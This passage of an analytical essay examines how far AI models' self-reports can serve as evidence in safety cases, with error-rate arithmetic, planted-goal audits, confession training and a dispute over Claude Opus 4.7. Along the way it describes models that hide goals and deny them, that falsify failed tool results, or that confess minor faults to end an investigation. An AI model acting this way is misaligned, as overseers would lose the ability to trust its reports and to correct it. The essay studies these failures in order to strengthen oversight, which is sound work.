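The 96% in the table assumes that the state was fairly likely to begin with. In ordinary use, serious concealment should be much rarer. Suppose it happens in one session in 100,000, and the model admits it 20% of the time but also falsely admits it in 0.1% of other sessions. A million sessions would then contain ten real cases. The model would admit two of them and make about 1,000 false admissions, so investigators would read around 500 transcripts for each real case they found.

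That is still far better than reading transcripts at random, which would take about 100,000 transcripts per case. The workload isn't unusual either. Anthropic describes an internal monitor of its coding tool that flags about 10,000 items a week, with a second model filtering out common false alarms.

A detailed admission can also lead to evidence that doesn't depend on how reliable the model's self-descriptions are. If a model writes that it made a test pass by typing the expected value into the code, an investigator can check the code for that line. A statement like "I may have subtle goals I'm unaware of" contains nothing specific enough to check this way.

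### Why injected concepts are a poor stand-in for goals

The 20% in these calculations comes from experiments in which researchers added single vectors, under the most favourable conditions, to a model that knew to look for them. A goal acquired in training would be stored in the weights, could affect many layers, and might be active only in situations the researchers hadn't thought to create.

A goal would also be part of the model's normal activity. If models detect injections mainly as anomalies, as the open-model experiments suggest, a goal that has shaped their activations since training may not be anomalous enough to detect. The detection rate for goals could therefore be well below 20%. It could also be higher, since a model might infer a goal from its own past behaviour or from text about it in the training data. A reviewer can't determine from the injection results whether the rate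 is higher or lower.

Models with planted goals make a better test. Anthropic has used such models to measure how well its audits work. An automated audit identified 7 of 10 planted quirks in versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In another exercise, a person working with an automated agent picked out all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging two harmless ones. These results measure whole investigations, but a developer could use the same kind of model to measure how often a direct question gets an honest answer.

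Even that rate would apply only to models with no reason to mislead. Suppose a model has a goal that its developer would remove if they discovered it, and the model can represent that fact. If it therefore always denies having the goal, and models without the goal always deny it too, a denial leaves the probability that the goal is present at 10%. If models without the goal occasionally claim to have it, a denial slightly raises that probability.

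A reviewer can't correct the calculation by assuming a somewhat lower reporting rate, because the relevant rate is the one for models whose problems nobody has detected. Testing models with planted goals helps only if some of those models have also learned to conceal their goals. Only one of Anthropic's main exercises used a model that researchers had extensively trained to make its problem hard to discover.

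A model's admission of a fault is better evidence than a denial, because a model usually has less reason to invent a fault than to hide one. Admissions can still be misleading, because a model might confess to something minor to end an investigation, or agree with an accusation because it tends to agree with users.

### Averages and agreement

A low mismatch rate can hide a high error rate on the few claims that matter most. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims about its processing. Of these, 9,990 concern routine steps, and 2% of them are wrong. The other ten concern whether the model concealed something, and all ten are wrong. The overall mismatch rate is 2.1%, and a random sample of a few hundred claims would probably include none of the ten.

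The high-stakes claims may also come from unusual situations. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or responded unexpectedly, mainly in difficult agentic tasks. Sampling more transcripts from easy tasks would not help much in measuring that problem. A developer who wants to rely on a model's statement "I didn't alter the results" needs to test such statements in cases where the model could have altered the results, including some where it did.

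The third use of self-description is to combine it with other evidence, such as a probe. This works well when their errors are independent. Suppose the model reports a state 20% of the time when it is present and 1% of the time when it is absent, while a probe flags the state 80% of the time when it is present and 10% of the time when it is absent. A report multiplies the odds that the state is present by 20, and a positive probe result multiplies them by 8. Together they would raise an initial probability of 10% to about 95%.

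But the probe might respond whenever the model is about to write an admission, whether or not the admission is true. Its agreement would then add no evidence, and the probability would stay at 69%. This could happen if the researchers trained the probe on the model's own reports, or if the question put the concept into the activations. The developer has to measure the combined error rate on planted cases, recording both results for each case.

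Some disagreements between a model's self-description and interpretability evidence are more informative than others. If a probe detects concealment and the model outputs a denial, an investigator knows where to look next. A safety case that reports only agreement omits this information.

### Training models to report on themselves

If ordinary training doesn't make self-descriptions reliable, developers could train for reliability directly. Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed this in 2023, mainly to investigate whether models have experiences. They suggested training a model on questions about itself that researchers can check, while avoiding training that would push it toward claiming or denying experiences. They hoped that accurate self-report would carry over to questions that nobody can check.

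Belinda Li, who trains models to explain their own computations, argues for this approach in *Introspective Interpretability*. She says the descriptions should be grounded as well as accurate, and better than those a second model could give with the same training, computation and access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

The model is trained to put the results of interpretability experiments into words. Li reports that, in early experiments on three types of explanation, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, particularly when there were few training examples. It is not yet known whether this carries over to types of question that were missing from the training. That is the main question for a safety case, because nobody has a large set of checked answers about dangerous goals to train on.

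High scores can also be misleading. When a model continues "Paris is the capital of", it obviously depends more on "Paris" and "capital" than on "the". It can learn to say so without any access to its own processing, and Li warns that many training examples may be this easy. The evaluation therefore needs cases where the obvious explanation is wrong.

Other methods get models to report faults or hidden behaviours. OpenAI has trained models to write confessions, separate statements after the main answer about where they failed to follow instructions. The training rewards a confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a fault. Introspection adapters are small sets of additional weights that make a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. Researchers train the adapters on models with planted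 behaviours, so the correct descriptions are known.

To judge a model's confessions, a reviewer needs the share of faults that the model confessed and the share of faultless runs in which it confessed anyway. The share of all runs that contain an unconfessed fault can mislead. If a model breaks its instructions in 10% of test runs and confesses in half of those, that share is only 5%, even though the model failed to confess half of its faults. Confessions also can't cover faults that the model doesn't represent as faults. If it has misread an instruction, it will sincerely report that it complied.

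### When training spoils the evidence

Training on self-descriptions can also make them worthless as evidence. Li gives the example of a medical assistant whose diagnosis shifts towards whatever the user suggests. A developer could train it to state that it relies only on clinically relevant symptoms, and Li hopes that, with the right training, its behaviour would change to match. But if only the words change, the developer has trained the model to give a false assurance, and the statement will read the same as if it were true.

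Training a model to explain itself may change how it behaves, so labels that accurately described it before training may be false afterwards. Li suggests generating new labels as training proceeds, or at intervals. Hoping instead that the behaviour doesn't shift much would be a weak basis for a safety case.

If researchers know that a model has a planted goal, they can reward the model for admitting this and penalise it for denying it. If they don't know, they can reward only answers that sound right to them, whether or not those answers are correct. Models with and without the goal then both learn to deny having it, so a denial no longer helps researchers tell them apart.

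Developers may unintentionally train a model to stop admitting a fault it still has. If they respond to an admission by retraining the model until it stops admitting the fault, they may have removed the fault or, as with Anthropic's hidden-objective model, only the admission.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.7

A dispute about Claude Opus 4.7 shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened. Anthropic assessed the model's welfare partly through interviews and probes for emotion concepts. The probe readings for negative emotions were lower when the questions concerned the model's own circumstances than when they concerned a distressed user. The readings changed little when the interviewer framed the model's circumstances more positively.

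Critics concluded that the model had learned which answers Anthropic approved of. Some of its answers echoed the company's phrases, and it described its situation differently in other settings. They also found it suspicious that the framing made so little difference, because they thought the positive versions would have annoyed a candid respondent. They suggested many possible causes, including training data about earlier welfare assessments and reminders that Anthropic inserts into conversations, but none has been confirmed so far.

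Chris Olah of Anthropic said that the company knew of no training that could be expected to damage the honesty of the model's self-reports. That may well be right, but training on other tasks can change how a model talks about itself, and nobody has shown that Opus 4.7 would have given different answers if its state had been worse.

The critics' case has its own weakness. One critic put the accusation to Opus 4.7 in a setting meant to feel safe, and the model largely agreed, but it added that its answer was another self-report and might be what the questioner wanted to hear. If steady answers under different framings and varying answers in different settings both count as signs of training, it is hard to see what the model could have written to count against the theory. The critics did allow that the model's state may really differ during an evaluation and that the model may be reporting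 it honestly.

Activations are probably harder to fake than words, which is why some readers thought the probe readings supported Anthropic. But if a developer keeps the training changes that lower the readings, it is selecting for low readings. The probe readings and interview answers could then both improve because training selected for better results, even if the underlying state did not change.

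An experiment would help more than further interviews. Anthropic could train two copies of a model, leaving text about welfare assessments out of one copy's training data, and give both the same frustrating tasks. If only the copy trained without that text reported frustration, but other measures showed similar effects in both, the critics would have a much stronger case. The same design would work for safety if Anthropic planted a goal instead of causing frustration, and left out text about alignment tests instead of welfare assessments.

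Opus 4.7 suggested treating its endorsement of Claude's constitution as evidence that training had instilled the values, not as evidence that the values were good. A reviewer could similarly read "I have no dangerous goals" as evidence that the model has learned what a safe model would write.

### What a reviewer could require

A reviewer who finds a self-description among the evidence in a safety case could ask the developer to meet the following conditions.

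1. **State which claim it supports, and remove it.** If the case fails without a model's denial, the reviewer should reject it. An admission can stay in the case as the start of an investigation, along with what the investigators found.
2. **Give both error rates for that kind of state.** The developer should measure how often the model reports the state when it is present and when it is absent, using planted cases in the same model. Rates for injected concepts don't count as rates for goals.
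3. **Include models that have learned to conceal.** If the self-description fails on these, the developer can use it only where there is independent reason to think that the model isn't trying to mislead.
4. **Disclose the relevant training.** This covers any reward for what the model states about the subject, any documents in the training data that describe the assessment, and any retraining that followed an admission.
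5. **Repeat the tests after the last significant training.** Anthropic expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need a fresh alignment audit. It exempts only small additions that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation and give no reason to expect a change in the relevant behaviour. The same rule would suit self-descriptions.
6. **Test the high-stakes claims separately.** The 300 or so error-free trials needed to show a rate below 1% must all be independent cases of the relevant kind. Ten thousand routine cases can't replace them.
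7. **Show that the supporting evidence is independent.** The developer should report how often the self-description and the probe were wrong together on planted cases, and how the researchers chose the probe's training labels.
8. **Publish the questions and all the answers.** Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to form their own view from the evidence, without relying on an evaluator's judgement. For self-descriptions, that means releasing the prompts, the number of attempts and the answers that didn't fit, with as few redactions as possible.
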